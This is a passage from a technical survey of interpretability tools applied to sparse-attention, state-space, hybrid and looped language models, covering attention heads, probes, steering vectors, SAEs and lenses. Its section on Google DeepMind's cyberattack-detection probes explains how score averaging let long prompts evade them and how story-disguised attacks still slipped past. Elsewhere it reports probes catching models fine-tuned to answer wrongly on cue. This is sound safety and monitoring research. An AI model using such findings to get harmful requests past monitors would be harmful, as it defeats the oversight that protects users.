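| Qwen3-8B, MoBA | 513 of 1,152 | 21.1 | 89.6 | 50.5 | 94.4 |

The method transfers, but the finding that a few heads cause the loss does not hold for MoBA. In NSA-8B, which shares a base model with MiniCPM4.1-8B, three of the four heads are the original blind heads. In another model of the MiniCPM4 family, repairing the three heads with full attention reduced accuracy at finding a text's most common words from 45.5% to 33.9%, so these heads do more than retrieve single facts.

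DeepSeek-V3.2 scores tokens one by one, which avoids the averaging problem. It got 100% right at 32,000, 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, and attending to every token did not improve its score. Zhang and Chen tested it only on this task, and smaller losses might not show in scores this close to the maximum.

### One entry for many tokens

*DeepSeek-V4* describes a larger change: the model merges neighbouring tokens before its heads attend to them. Most layers alternate between two schemes. One merges every four tokens into an entry, and an indexer picks the best 512 entries in the Flash model or 1,024 in the larger Pro model. The other merges every 128 tokens into an entry and lets the heads attend to all the entries. Heads can also attend to the last 128 tokens uncompressed.

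In the 128-token scheme, an entry is

$$C_i = \sum_{j \in \text{block } i} S_j \odot (W_{KV} h_j),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The model computes the weights $S_j$ from the tokens, and for each coordinate they sum to one over the block. The four-token scheme works similarly, but each entry also draws on the previous four tokens and so mixes eight.

A head's attention weight now applies to an entry made from several tokens, so often no single number shows how much the head attends to each token. For example, suppose an entry with two coordinates is made from the tokens "Paris" and "1889". The first coordinate weights "Paris" at 90% and "1889" at 10%, and the second weights them at 20% and 80%. If a head gives the entry a weight of 0.5, "Paris" has a weight of 0.45 in the first coordinate and 0.10 in the second. Apart from a rescaling of the entry, a researcher can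 still split the head's output exactly into one vector per token, but those vectors are harder to display and compare than a row of weights.

The same entry also serves as both key and value for every head in the layer. $W_{KV}$ therefore appears in both the QK and OV maps of each head, and patching an entry changes the attention weights as well as the content that heads copy. A researcher can separate the two effects by holding the attention weights fixed during the patch. An induction head would have to copy "B" from an entry that blends it with neighbouring tokens, unless the earlier "B" fell within the last 128 tokens.

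Each head has a learned constant in the denominator of its softmax, so its attention weights can add up to almost zero. This should make an inactive head easy to recognise, whereas in many other models heads put much of their weight on the first token.

The formula also applies to steering. Adding the same vector to every token shifts all the scores behind $S_j$ equally, so the weights don't change. Because the weights sum to one, the vector's image under $W_{KV}$ appears in the entry at full strength, again ignoring rescaling. If the vector were added to only one of 128 tokens and the weights were even, it would shrink to roughly 1/128 of that strength. This derivation still needs to be tested experimentally.

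### Reading patterns over a million tokens

Over a million tokens, one head's full attention pattern has $10^6 \times 10^6 = 10^{12}$ entries, about half of which are zero because tokens cannot attend to later ones. Storing every entry at two bytes each takes 2 terabytes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 43 layers of 64 heads, so with full attention its patterns would take about 5,500 terabytes. Sparse and compressed attention make the patterns far smaller.

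| Attention | Most entries per token | Weights per head | Storage per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1,000,000 | $10^{12}$ | 2,000 GB |
| Best 2,048 tokens, as in DeepSeek-V3.2 | 2,048 | $2.0 \times 10^9$ | 4.1 GB |
| V4-Flash, four tokens per entry | 512 + 128 | $6.4 \times 10^8$ | 1.3 GB |
| V4-Flash, 128 tokens per entry | 7,812 + 128 | $7.9 \times 10^9$ | 16 GB |

The storage savings apply only to records of the positions the heads attended to. To find out why a passage was never selected, a researcher needs the indexer's scores, and V4-Flash computes up to $2.5 \times 10^{11}$ of them in each layer that has an indexer. Saving the attention pattern only for the answer's few tokens takes much less storage, about 2 megabytes per token per head even with full attention, but it misses information that reached the answer through tokens in between.

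Rosser and colleagues designed Stream to trace such routes in models with full attention. Stream divides the text into blocks, typically of 32 tokens. For each block, it repeatedly splits the candidate stretches of earlier text in half and keeps the $k$ highest-scoring halves, until only $k$ blocks remain. It then searches for the smallest $k$ at which the model still generates the same next two tokens. Stream's memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text, and its running time grows only slightly faster.

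Stream removed 97–99% of the links between tokens in written reasoning of up to 10,000 tokens. In tests of retrieving a hidden fact from texts of up to 20,000 tokens, it removed 90–96%. It can remove so many because very few tokens usually receive most of the attention, as *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) also observed. Rosser and colleagues compared a successful and a failed retrieval in a 1,000-token text and found that the hidden fact seemed to reach the output by two routes, one through blocks in the middle of the text.

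Stream's results cover texts far shorter than a million tokens, and the two models had only 1 and 1.5 billion parameters. Two matching tokens are a lenient test, and Rosser and colleagues make no causal claims. The heads that stood out also varied with text length. Stream is itself a block selector, and its early rounds evaluate a long stretch of text by a single block at the start. It could therefore drop an important passage further in, much as the selectors in Zhang and Chen's study do.

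Another option is to train the model to use fewer attention links. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that a 1-billion-parameter Llama, limited to 8,192 tokens, kept about 0.4% of its links and found hidden facts as well as the dense version did (91.9% against 91.8%). The paper describes interpretability at 64,000 to 128,000 tokens as an open challenge.

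### Probes fitted on short inputs

Tools that don't analyze attention heads can also fail on long inputs. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, then tested them on harmful requests placed before, after or between large collections of code. Comparable harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

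| Probe | Training prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | Short | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | Short | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention-trained, highest-scoring tokens | Short | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Highest average over 10 tokens | Short | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
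| Attention-weighted average | Short and long | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

The probe fails because it averages scores across all tokens. Suppose a harmful request has 200 tokens that each score 5, and every other token in the prompt scores −1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is 0.2, which a probe with a threshold of zero would flag. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is almost −1, so the probe would miss the request.

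Taking the highest score avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt would cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. Kramár and colleagues' main fix is to compute an attention-weighted average within every window of 10 tokens and take the highest average. This reduces the effect of isolated high scores, but a short harmful passage still stands out. Training on long prompts led to slightly fewer missed attacks but cost 22 times as much.

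Much of what the probes learned from short prompts therefore still applied to long ones. The main problem was how they combined the scores, which is easy to fix once noticed. Before the fix, the linear probe had a low false-alarm rate on long prompts, so it would have looked reliable to anyone who tested it only on harmless traffic. The work informed probes that Google now runs on Gemini, although the chosen design still missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories.

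Steering has no such averaging step, because the vector acts on each token separately. Its strength could still change in long contexts, where the vector enters the keys and values of hundreds of thousands of tokens. DS4's informal checks on DeepSeek-V4-Flash used short questions, so they did not test whether a direction fitted on short prompts has the same effect near the model's million-token limit.

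## State-space, recurrent and hybrid language models

Sparse and compressed attention reduce what a model stores about earlier tokens, but the store still grows with the text. A recurrent language model instead has a fixed-size memory, the state, which it updates at every token, so each new token takes the same amount of work however long the preceding text is. The best-known recent examples are RWKV and Mamba, a state-space model. Many newer models are hybrids, which combine recurrent layers with fewer attention layers. Recurrent and hybrid models both keep the residual stream, and researchers have refitted probes, lenses, steering vectors and SAEs to it with few changes. But recurrent layers carry information from earlier tokens in the state, and few tools work on the state directly.

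### How a recurrent layer updates its state

In the simplest case, the state is a single number $s_t$:

$$s_t = a_t s_{t-1} + b_t x_t, \qquad y_t = c_t s_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the input from token $t$, $a_t$ sets how much of the old state remains, $b_t$ sets how much of the new input enters, and $c_t$ scales the output $y_t$. Earlier state-space layers use the same three values for every token, whereas Mamba computes them from each token, so it can store some tokens and skip others.

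The table compares a layer that always has $a = b = 0.5$ with a selective layer that stores the first input ($a = 0$, $b = 1$) and ignores the rest ($a = 1$, $b = 0$).

| Token | Input | State, fixed layer | State, selective layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 8 |
| 4 | 2 | 2.25 | 8 |

In the fixed layer, the effect of the 8 fades. The inputs 0, 0, 0 and 4.5 would also produce the final state of 2.25, so no one can recover the separate inputs from the state alone.

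Real layers have much larger states. In Mamba-2 and similar designs, which many researchers group under the name linear attention, each head has a matrix as its state:

$$S_t = a_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t = \sum_{j \le t} (a_{j+1} \cdots a_t)\,(k_j \cdot q_t)\, v_j.$$

The sum on the right is attention with a decay factor in place of the softmax, so a researcher can compute an implied attention pattern for such a layer. But an attention layer stores each token's key and value separately, while a recurrent layer adds them all into one matrix, where tokens with similar keys interfere. Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in recent Qwen models, reduces this interference by erasing what the matrix holds under the new token's key before adding the new value.

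A Mamba layer adds its output to the residual stream just as an attention layer does. In the notation used so far, the equations that Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) give in *Towards Universality* become

$$h_{\ell+1,t} = h_{\ell,t} + W_{\text{out}}(y_t \odot g_t),$$

where $y_t$ is the layer's reading of its state and $g_t$ is a gate that depends on $h_{\ell,t}$. Just before the state update, a short convolution blends the current token's input with those of the three tokens before it. Mamba has no separate feed-forward block. RWKV does have a counterpart to one: its layers alternate between a part that uses the state and a part that processes each position on its own.

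### What the state changes for the tools

Qwen3.6-27B, a hybrid, has a residual stream 5,120 numbers wide, according to the model card reproduced in Hugging Face's *Qwen3.6 27B*. Each recurrent layer has 48 value heads of dimension 128, which implies a state of $48 \times 128 \times 128 = 786{,}432$ numbers. An attention layer in the same model stores 2,048 numbers per token, so after 384 tokens it holds as many numbers as a recurrent layer's state. The attention layer's store keeps growing with each token, while the recurrent layer has to fit new text into a state of fixed size.

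A probe on the residual stream at the current token detects only what the layers have read out of their recurrent states, so it misses information that is stored there but that no layer is using. A monitor that runs on every token could have detected this information when it entered the state, because everything that enters the state passes through the stream first. But its readings would not show whether the state still contains the information.

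Patching is coarser in recurrent models than in transformers, because replacing a recurrent state replaces the summary of all the text so far. In a transformer, a researcher can replace the key and value of one earlier token. To test a single token in a recurrent model, the researcher has to patch what enters the state at that token and rerun the later updates.

A steering vector added to the stream also enters the state, and how long it stays there depends on the decay. In the example above, adding 1 to the state after the first token leaves 0.125 three tokens later in the fixed layer and 1 in the selective layer. In Mamba, the vector can also change $a_t$ and $b_t$, since the model computes both from the stream. The state also gives researchers a new place to intervene, where one edit can affect many later tokens.

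### Steering, lenses and probes on Mamba and RWKV

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) ran the main test of method transfer in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* They applied three methods from work on transformers to recurrent models with almost no changes.

For steering, they used pairs of two-choice prompts on seven behaviours, including refusal, sycophancy, hallucination and survival instinct. The selected answer showed the behaviour in one prompt of each pair and the opposite in the other. They computed the steering vectors at the answer letter. They compared Mamba 2.8b with BTLM-3b, a transformer trained on text from the same collection. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most about 0.15 in Mamba (for survival instinct) and 0.2 in BTLM (for hallucination). It hardly affected sycophancy in either model.

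In a comparison of models with about 7 billion parameters, steering had less effect on RWKV-v5 than on Llama 2 for some behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, but its effect was more predictable. Positive and negative multiples of the steering vector shifted RWKV's behaviour in opposite directions fairly consistently across layers, while larger multiples sometimes had a weaker effect on Llama 2.

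The evidence here that steering works on recurrent models is stronger than the evidence that it works less well on them than on transformers. For every setting, Paulo and colleagues reported the effect at the layer where it was largest, which inflates the figures for all four models. They also did not rescale the vectors to a common length, so the same multiplier can change activations by different amounts in different models, and they did not compare the effects with those of random vectors.

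They then computed the same kind of vector from the states instead of the stream, a method they call state steering. This also changed behaviour in Mamba and RWKV. Steering the stream and the state together usually had slightly more effect than steering either one, but less than the sum of the two effects, as we would expect if the vector in the stream had already shifted the state. For survival instinct in Mamba, where the responses were erratic, the combination did slightly worse.

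State steering seems most useful for free text, because the effect of one edit can last. Paulo and colleagues took the difference between the states produced by one pair of instructions, "Use French" and "Write in English". They added half of it to RWKV's state once, at the last token before its reply. When asked for a story about dogs, the model wrote it in French. A vector for text-message style produced a chatty post about new AirPods at normal strength and only "U ok?" at double strength. These are selected examples, and the paper does not report how often the method works.

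The second method, the tuned lens, predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer of a 3-billion-parameter RWKV and Mamba models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and it improved steadily with depth, as in transformers. Both lenses did worse on Mamba's early layers than on those of the other models, probably because of Mamba's embeddings rather than its recurrence. These Mamba models use the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so a lens applied to an early layer mostly returns the input word.

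The third test is the closest to a safety application. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". They trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested them on hard questions with "Bob". Over 11 tasks, difference-of-means probes had an average AUROC of 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on BTLM, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means the probe ranks every true answer above every false one.

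The averages hide large differences between tasks. The table shows difference-of-means probes next to the models' own answers on hard "Bob" questions.

| Task | Mamba's answers | Probe on Mamba | BTLM's answers | Probe on BTLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Book authors | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Subtraction | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Multiplication | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
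| Modular addition | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

The fine-tuning seems not to have worked on the science questions, since the models' answers were still mostly correct, which left little for a probe to uncover. The rows for authors and subtraction are more informative because the models' answers were systematically wrong, yet the probes still recovered much of the truth, about equally well in both architectures. On modular addition, the probes did no better than guessing, but the models may have been unable to solve hard questions in the first place.

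Paulo and colleagues also used the probes' outputs at all layers to detect when a model had switched to "Bob" behaviour. Their detector scored 0.76 to 0.82 on Mamba and 0.81 to 0.85 on BTLM, depending on the type of probe. They did not train probes on the state or attempt circuit analysis.

### Similar features and circuits, one token later

Wang and colleagues tested whether Mamba and transformers also learn the same features. They trained SAEs with 24,576 features on the residual stream after every layer of Mamba-130m and of Pythia-160M, a transformer with the same tokenizer and training text. For each Pythia feature, they then searched all the Mamba SAEs for the feature whose activations correlated best with it over a million tokens. Each model has its own SAEs, so this comparison works even if one model's residual stream is a rotation of the other's.

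The best match across architectures had an average correlation of 0.74. That is low for a "shared" feature, but only slightly below the 0.76 average between two Pythia models with different random seeds. Two sets of SAEs on the same Pythia model averaged 0.81. Most of the mismatch therefore comes from retraining the SAEs and the model, and little from changing the architecture. Features also appeared at about the same relative depth. RWKV gave similar results.

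The comparison is somewhat biased toward finding similar features. Mamba-130m has 24 layers and Pythia-160M has 12, so the search covered twice as many candidates in Mamba as in the second Pythia. The closest matches were also mostly simple features, such as those for a single word or punctuation mark. Features for more complex themes typically correlated at 0.3 to 0.8 in both architectures, so it is unclear whether two such features mean the same thing.

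Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, report an even more striking agreement, but their evidence is much weaker. They compared one middle layer of Mamba-130m with one of Pythia-70m on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. For each Mamba feature $m$ and Pythia feature $p$, they divided the number of tokens on which both fire by the number on which at least one does:

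$$J(m,p) = \frac{|a_m \cap a_p|}{|a_m \cup a_p|}.$$

Nagaraj and colleagues counted a feature as aligned if its best match had a $J$ above 0.35, and 99.98% of Mamba's features passed. But they chose that threshold after seeing the scores, which ran from only 0.23 to 0.41. If two features fire equally often, a $J$ of 0.35 means that they share just over half their tokens. Two unrelated features would reach the same score if each fired at random on 52% of tokens. The study did not measure how high chance matches score. The maximum of 0.41 is also oddly low, given that more than 30% of the Pythia features in the study by Wang and colleagues had a match that correlated above 0.95.

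The dictionaries also differed in size, with 12,288 features for Mamba and 32,768 for Pythia. Pythia's larger dictionary makes a match for each Mamba feature more likely, and Mamba's smaller one may merge unrelated concepts. Nagaraj and colleagues found a Mamba feature that fires on table timestamps, web addresses and hyphens, while its match in Pythia fires only on the timestamps. They suggest that Mamba combines such details because its state is limited, but acknowledge that the smaller dictionary could have the same effect.

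Wang and colleagues looked in Mamba for a circuit like the transformer induction heads that complete "A B … A" with B. They patched the states of one layer at a time and found that layer 17 mattered most. Its convolution combines A and B, and the layer stores the result in its state and retrieves B from it at the second A. A transformer also combines the pair first, at B's position, and looks it up later. The algorithm is therefore the same, although they compared the circuits only by inspection.

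Mamba writes the pair into its state at the token after B, whereas a transformer holds this information at B. Wang and colleagues call this delay the off-by-one motif. The layer could write B immediately, and they do not know why it doesn't. Someone who patched the input to layer 17's state only at B's position would see little effect and might wrongly conclude that Mamba has no induction circuit.

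Danielle Ensign and Adrià Garriga-Alonso found the same shift in 2024 when they studied how Mamba completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The convolution in layer 39 of their model moved the names one position forward, and the layer's state stored them linearly. They also adapted an automatic circuit-finding method to Mamba. That year, Arnab Sen Sharma, David Atkinson and David Bau applied causal tracing to factual recall in Mamba. As in transformers, middle layers mattered most at the subject's last token, and later layers mattered most at the end of the prompt. They also found that a method for editing single facts in transformers worked on Mamba.

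### A steering method built for state-space models

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) designed an intervention specifically for state-space models. It aims to make a model more accurate, whereas most steering pushes a model towards a chosen behaviour. They first looked for a layer where information seems to pass through a small part of the weights, and chose layer 20 in Mamba-130M. There they looked for parts of the activation that vary strongly with Mamba's step size, which controls how much each token changes the state. They switched these parts off one at a time, then multiplied the 435 most important by 5 and another 155 by 2.

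Mohan and colleagues report an average gain of 8.27% over the same models without steering, across seven models and six benchmarks. They do not compare the method with ordinary steering vectors, so it is unclear whether a method built around the state has any advantage over them.

The figures also have problems. The average gain for Mamba is 23.32%, but the largest gain on any benchmark is 17.5%, on the instruction-following test IFEval. In a separate comparison of layers, the same intervention leaves IFEval accuracy at its unsteered level of 72.5%, and it does better than steering other layers only because they lower accuracy. The seven models appear to include one that Mohan and colleagues had already steered and one they had redesigned.

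Some of the supporting test results are questionable. Mamba-130M scores 100% on LongBench v2, a difficult test of long documents, with inputs cut to 256 tokens. Llama-3.1-8B, a far stronger model, scores 29.8% in tests by Hao and colleagues, so the two scores can't measure the same ability. On RULER, another long-context test, steering raised the average from 72.6% to 78.3% for the 130-million-parameter Mamba but only from 85.1% to 86.8% for the 2.8-billion-parameter version. Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not carry over to very large models or demanding reasoning tasks.

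### Qwen3.6-27B, the "standard transformer" that is a hybrid

Recurrent layers take little compute on long texts but are poor at exact recall, so designers often keep some attention layers, making the model a hybrid. The Qwen3.5 models have three recurrent layers for every attention layer, and IBM's Granite 4.0 models have four attention layers out of 40. Nvidia's Nemotron-H and Kimi Linear are also hybrids.

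Some researchers have used hybrids without noting that they are hybrids. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, used Qwen3.6-27B as their "standard baseline" and described it as a transformer with 64 separate layers. According to the model card, those layers form 16 groups, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one attention layer, for a total of 48 recurrent layers and 16 attention layers. The Qwen team's announcement, *Qwen3.6-27B* (Alibaba Cloud), may have added to the confusion by calling the model "dense", which in that context means only that it is not a mixture-of-experts model.

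The Jacobian lens works on at least one hybrid, Qwen3.6-27B. Wang and Reid fitted the lens with the original procedure on 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each. They gave the model a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. Using the lens's map from layer 24 to the final layer, they could recover "Italy", although the word was not in the prompt and about three-quarters of the layers in between are recurrent.

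This makes sense, because recurrent updates are differentiable and the lens averages over effects on later tokens, including effects that pass through the state. But 128 tokens is short compared with the roughly 262,000 that Qwen3.6-27B accepts without modification, so the test provides little evidence about concepts that have been in the state for a long time.

Other tools have also transferred to hybrid models. Qwen-Scope includes SAEs for Qwen3.5 models, including Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has both experts and recurrent layers according to *Architectural Comparison*, a user's post on Qwen's model page. Sadeghi and Becker mapped probes and steering vectors between three models, one of which was the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B. Probes transferred between a transformer and the hybrid about as well as between two transformers.

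### Which layers do the retrieval

Circuit findings about hybrids are less settled, and most concern retrieval from earlier in the text. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) switched off the attention layers in two RecurrentGemma models and Jamba-Mini-1.6, and retrieval accuracy fell to 0%. Keeping only 15% of the attention heads preserved near-perfect retrieval. They concluded that retrieval depends exclusively on attention.

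Later results from Qwen3.5 fit a weaker claim. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) measured how much worse the model predicted correct answers without its attention layers or without its recurrent layers. On questions that require retrieval, the loss (the negative log-probability of the right answer) rose by 5.3 without attention and by 1.5 without the recurrent layers. If the logarithms are natural, the right answer became about 200 times less likely without attention and 4.5 times less likely without the recurrent layers. When the model predicted the text of ordinary books, removing the recurrent layers hurt more than removing attention.

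The result of such an ablation depends on how a layer is switched off. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026), for example, ranks attention layers by setting their query and key matrices to zero and measuring the drop in recall. Every earlier token then gets the same score, so the layer still passes on an average of the text. Setting the layer's output to zero removes that average too.

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, explain why recurrent layers matter for retrieval. They gave hybrid models a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, they stopped the model after each layer in turn and found that it could not pick the right value until they included attention layer 19. They then intervened on the recurrent layers in the blocks of three that lie between attention layers.

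Two blocks stood out. Removing the first reduced accuracy from 100% to 1%, but its role was generic, because a linear map applied to each token separately could replace it on this task. The second, just before layer 19, determines what that layer looks up. Zeng and colleagues took this block's output at the last position of a prompt that asked about one key and inserted it into a prompt that asked about another. In 99% of cases, the model then answered the question from the first prompt. The same swap with any other block never worked. This suggests that recurrent layers build the query that the attention layer uses for the lookup.

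Removing that second block, however, left accuracy at 100%. Layer 19's attention to the right entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, but later attention layers still retrieved the answer. The equivalent removal cut accuracy to 13% in the smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B and to zero in a 1-billion-parameter Granite model. A researcher relying on ablation alone would have called the block essential in two of these models and irrelevant in the third. Intervening on single recurrent layers would also have missed the block's role, because these interventions had little effect except at the first layer.

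The division of labour held in both families, even though Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet and Granite uses Mamba-2. Zeng and colleagues replaced Granite's query-building blocks with those from Qwen3.5-9B and restored its accuracy to between 92% and 94%, without changing either model's weights. In larger Qwen3.5 models, however, a chain of blocks shares the work, and each block guides the next attention layer.

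*The Key Handoff* (2026) gives direct evidence that recurrent layers can retrieve facts, as attention layers do. The four hybrids it studied have between two and eight recurrent layers after the last attention layer, so no attention layer can use their output for the current token. Replacing the memory in those recurrent layers with one that contained a different fact made the answer that matched the new memory more likely in all four models. In normal use, retrieval by these layers seldom decides the answer, because attention has already made the right one much more likely than the alternatives.

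The second route makes it harder to remove information from a running model. In a transformer, deleting a passage's keys and values from every attention layer would be enough if no later token had attended to the passage. In a hybrid, the recurrent states would still contain traces of it, mixed with the rest of the text, and the only sure way to clear them is to rerun the model without the passage.

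## Looped, depth-recurrent and adaptive-computation transformers

A looped transformer, or depth-recurrent transformer, runs the residual stream through the same block of layers several times before predicting the next token. The recurrent models above instead repeat an update from one token to the next. Looping adds computation without adding weights, and it may let a model work through a problem without writing out its reasoning. Researchers have adapted lenses, probes and patching to looped models, but they have to choose which pass to read or edit, and a tool that works on one pass can fail on another.

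### One layer, several passes

Huginn, which Jonas Geiping and colleagues released in 2025, has 3.5 billion parameters. It runs two opening layers once, a core of four layers $r$ times, and two closing layers once. The user chooses $r$, and every pass through the core receives the output of the opening layers again. Ouro, which Rui-Jie Zhu and colleagues released the same year, has no separate core. Its 2.6-billion-parameter version runs all 48 of its layers four times. If $F$ is the repeated block, $s_t$ the state after pass $t$ and $e$ the output of Huginn's opening layers, then

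$$\text{Ouro: } s_t = F(s_{t-1}), \qquad \text{Huginn: } s_t = F(s_{t-1},\, e).$$

Ouro and Huginn also differ in how they were trained. Ouro's training applied the unembedding after every loop and scored all four predictions, a method called deep supervision. Huginn's training scored only the prediction after the closing layers, but varied $r$ at random.

Layer 30 of Ouro runs four times, so "layer 30" refers to four points in the computation. Wang and Reid count each execution of a layer as a separate virtual layer, so layer 30 runs as virtual layers 30, 78, 126 and 174 out of 192. By the same count, Huginn with 16 passes has $2 + 4 \times 16 + 2 = 68$ virtual layers.

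Standard recording software attaches a small function, called a hook, to each layer, and the hook stores the layer's output whenever the layer runs. In a looped model, the hook runs on every pass and overwrites the output it stored before, so only the output from the last pass remains, and no error message appears.

Wang and Reid solved this with virtual unrolling. Their adapter presents the model to the lens-fitting software as a stack of 192 or 68 separate layers, each with a hook that responds only to its own pass. The model's computation doesn't change, so the derivatives are exact. They also found other silent failures. If a user gives Huginn's code a single number of passes, it runs them all without tracking gradients, and every Jacobian is zero. Huginn also starts its core from random numbers, so two runs on the same text differ unless the researcher fixes the random seed.

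O'Neill and Reid (2026) point out in *Looped Latent Attention* that each loop writes its own keys and values for later tokens to attend to. When they kept only the final loop's keys and values in Ouro-1.4B and reused them in every loop, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 79.4% to zero. Anyone patching an earlier token's key in this model therefore has four versions to consider, one from each loop.

### Why one lens is not enough

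The Jacobian lens maps an activation to the words it tends to produce. Wang and Reid first fitted it in the usual way, from every virtual layer to the final state. On Ouro, this lens showed punctuation throughout the first three loops, but lenses fitted to the end of each loop showed meaningful words in those same loops.

The lens averages derivatives over many prompts, and the average is useful only if the derivatives are consistent across prompts. If slightly increasing an activation raises a later value by 1 for half the prompts and lowers it by 1 for the other half, the average is zero, even though the effect is large for every prompt. Consistency falls with distance in all the models tested, but distance alone does not explain Ouro's result. The table follows the concept "Italy" through the riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. In each row, both the starting state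 and the target state represent Italy.

| Map | Virtual layers crossed | Overall similarity to the target state (cosine) | Does "Italy" arrive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, middle layers to final state | 39 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Ouro, middle of a loop to the end of that loop | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | Yes |
| Ouro, middle of loop 2 to middle of loop 3 | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | No |

The map across Ouro's loop boundary reproduces the target state better overall than the map in Qwen, a hybrid without loops, but it loses the concept. Wang and Reid attribute this to deep supervision, which forces each loop to end in a state that the unembedding can decode. The next loop must then convert that state back into its own internal format. This conversion is nonlinear, so no averaged linear map can track the concept through it. The table traces only one concept in one riddle, but the editing experiments below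 suggest the same conclusion.

Using a separate lens for each loop shows the order in which Ouro works through a problem, which recording only the last pass would miss. For an easy question about the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, "Paris" is the top word by the end of loop 1. For the riddle, loop 1 shows only "boots", "footwear" and "shoe", and "Italy" appears in loop 2. For 47 + 38, "eighty" appears at the end of loop 2, but the answer doesn't settle in the middle layers until loop 4.

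### Ouro rebuilds what an edit removes

Wang and Reid tested edits by swapping one concept for another along lens directions while the model answered a question that depended on the original concept, then checking whether the answer changed to match. In Ouro, the swap succeeded in 38% of 192 trials when they applied it in loops 2, 3 and 4 together, close to the 42% they measured in Qwen3.6-27B. Editing a single loop succeeded in 21% of trials for loop 2, 29% for loop 3 and 25% for loop 4.

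When edits in loop 2 failed, the later loops had undone the change. The new answer reached a median rank of 7 at the end of loop 2 but fell to 44 by the end of loop 4, while the original answer returned to first place. Edits in loop 4 failed because the original answer already ranked first and one loop of editing was too little to displace it. Doubling the strength of the edit in all three loops lowered the share of successful swaps to 7%.

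The need to keep an edit up depends on the subject. These are the successes out of 48 trials in each category:

| Loops edited | Countries | Months | Animals | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 4 | 33 | 16 | 24 | 0 |
| 2 only | 31 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 4 only | 30 | 12 | 6 | 0 |

For countries, editing in one loop worked almost as well as editing in three. The whole advantage of sustained editing comes from months and animals, so sustained editing is better treated as a safe default than as a general rule for looped models.

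Deleting a concept gives similar results. When Wang and Reid removed the direction for the concept a question was about only in loop 2, all 42 of Ouro's correct answers stayed correct. Removing it in all three loops left 30 correct. Removing the ten directions that best reconstructed each state in loop 2 left only 6, so the later loops can restore one missing concept but not most of what the lens can read. Someone who deleted a suspected deception direction in one loop and saw no change could wrongly conclude that the model did not use it.

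### Huginn keeps content by recomputing it

Huginn has no supervised loop ends, and its content stays readable from pass to pass. When it is asked for the capital of the country famous for sushi, "Tokyo" is readable by the second or third pass and remains so through all 16. But each lens works only on the one or two passes before its target, so covering the whole model requires a separate lens for every pass or two.

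Edits have the same short reach. In Huginn, swapping concepts in only the last of three lens windows changed 25 of 192 answers (13%), as many as swapping them in all three. Swapping them in only the second-to-last window changed 5. The success rate is low partly because Huginn is weak and answers only 44% of the questions correctly without any edit.

Huginn maintains content through 16 passes by continually recomputing it from the repeated input $e$, rather than storing it in the state. When Wang and Reid cut off $e$ from pass 8 onwards, the answer's median rank fell from 11 just before the cut to 2,749 within one pass, and then to about 40,000, which is chance. When they replaced $e$ with the input from a different prompt, even as late as pass 12, the model switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 tests. This suggests another place to steer, since a vector added to $e$ would enter the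 core again on every pass. Wang and Reid swapped only whole inputs, so they did not test this.

Huginn's repetition allows a lens fitted for one pass to be reused on another, which is artefact transfer within a single model and makes lenses much less work to fit. Wang and Reid fitted one lens aimed at pass 8 and another aimed at pass 12, then compared the maps for layers at the same distance from each target. The maps had a cosine similarity of 0.9991, which fell to 0.43 when one of them was shifted by a single pass. In Ouro, the corresponding similarity averaged 0.885, compared with 0.555 for random pairs.

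### Reporting a concept

The two models also differed in which concepts they could report. Wang and Reid replaced a concept that a model had worked out and was about to name with another. The new concept was among the top five next words in 124 of 126 trials (98%) in Huginn, compared with 80% in Ouro and 69% in Qwen. They then injected a concept that the model was not processing and asked what it was thinking of. None of 97 injected concepts reached the top 100 words in Huginn, while Ouro gave the injected concept as its top answer 31% of the time.

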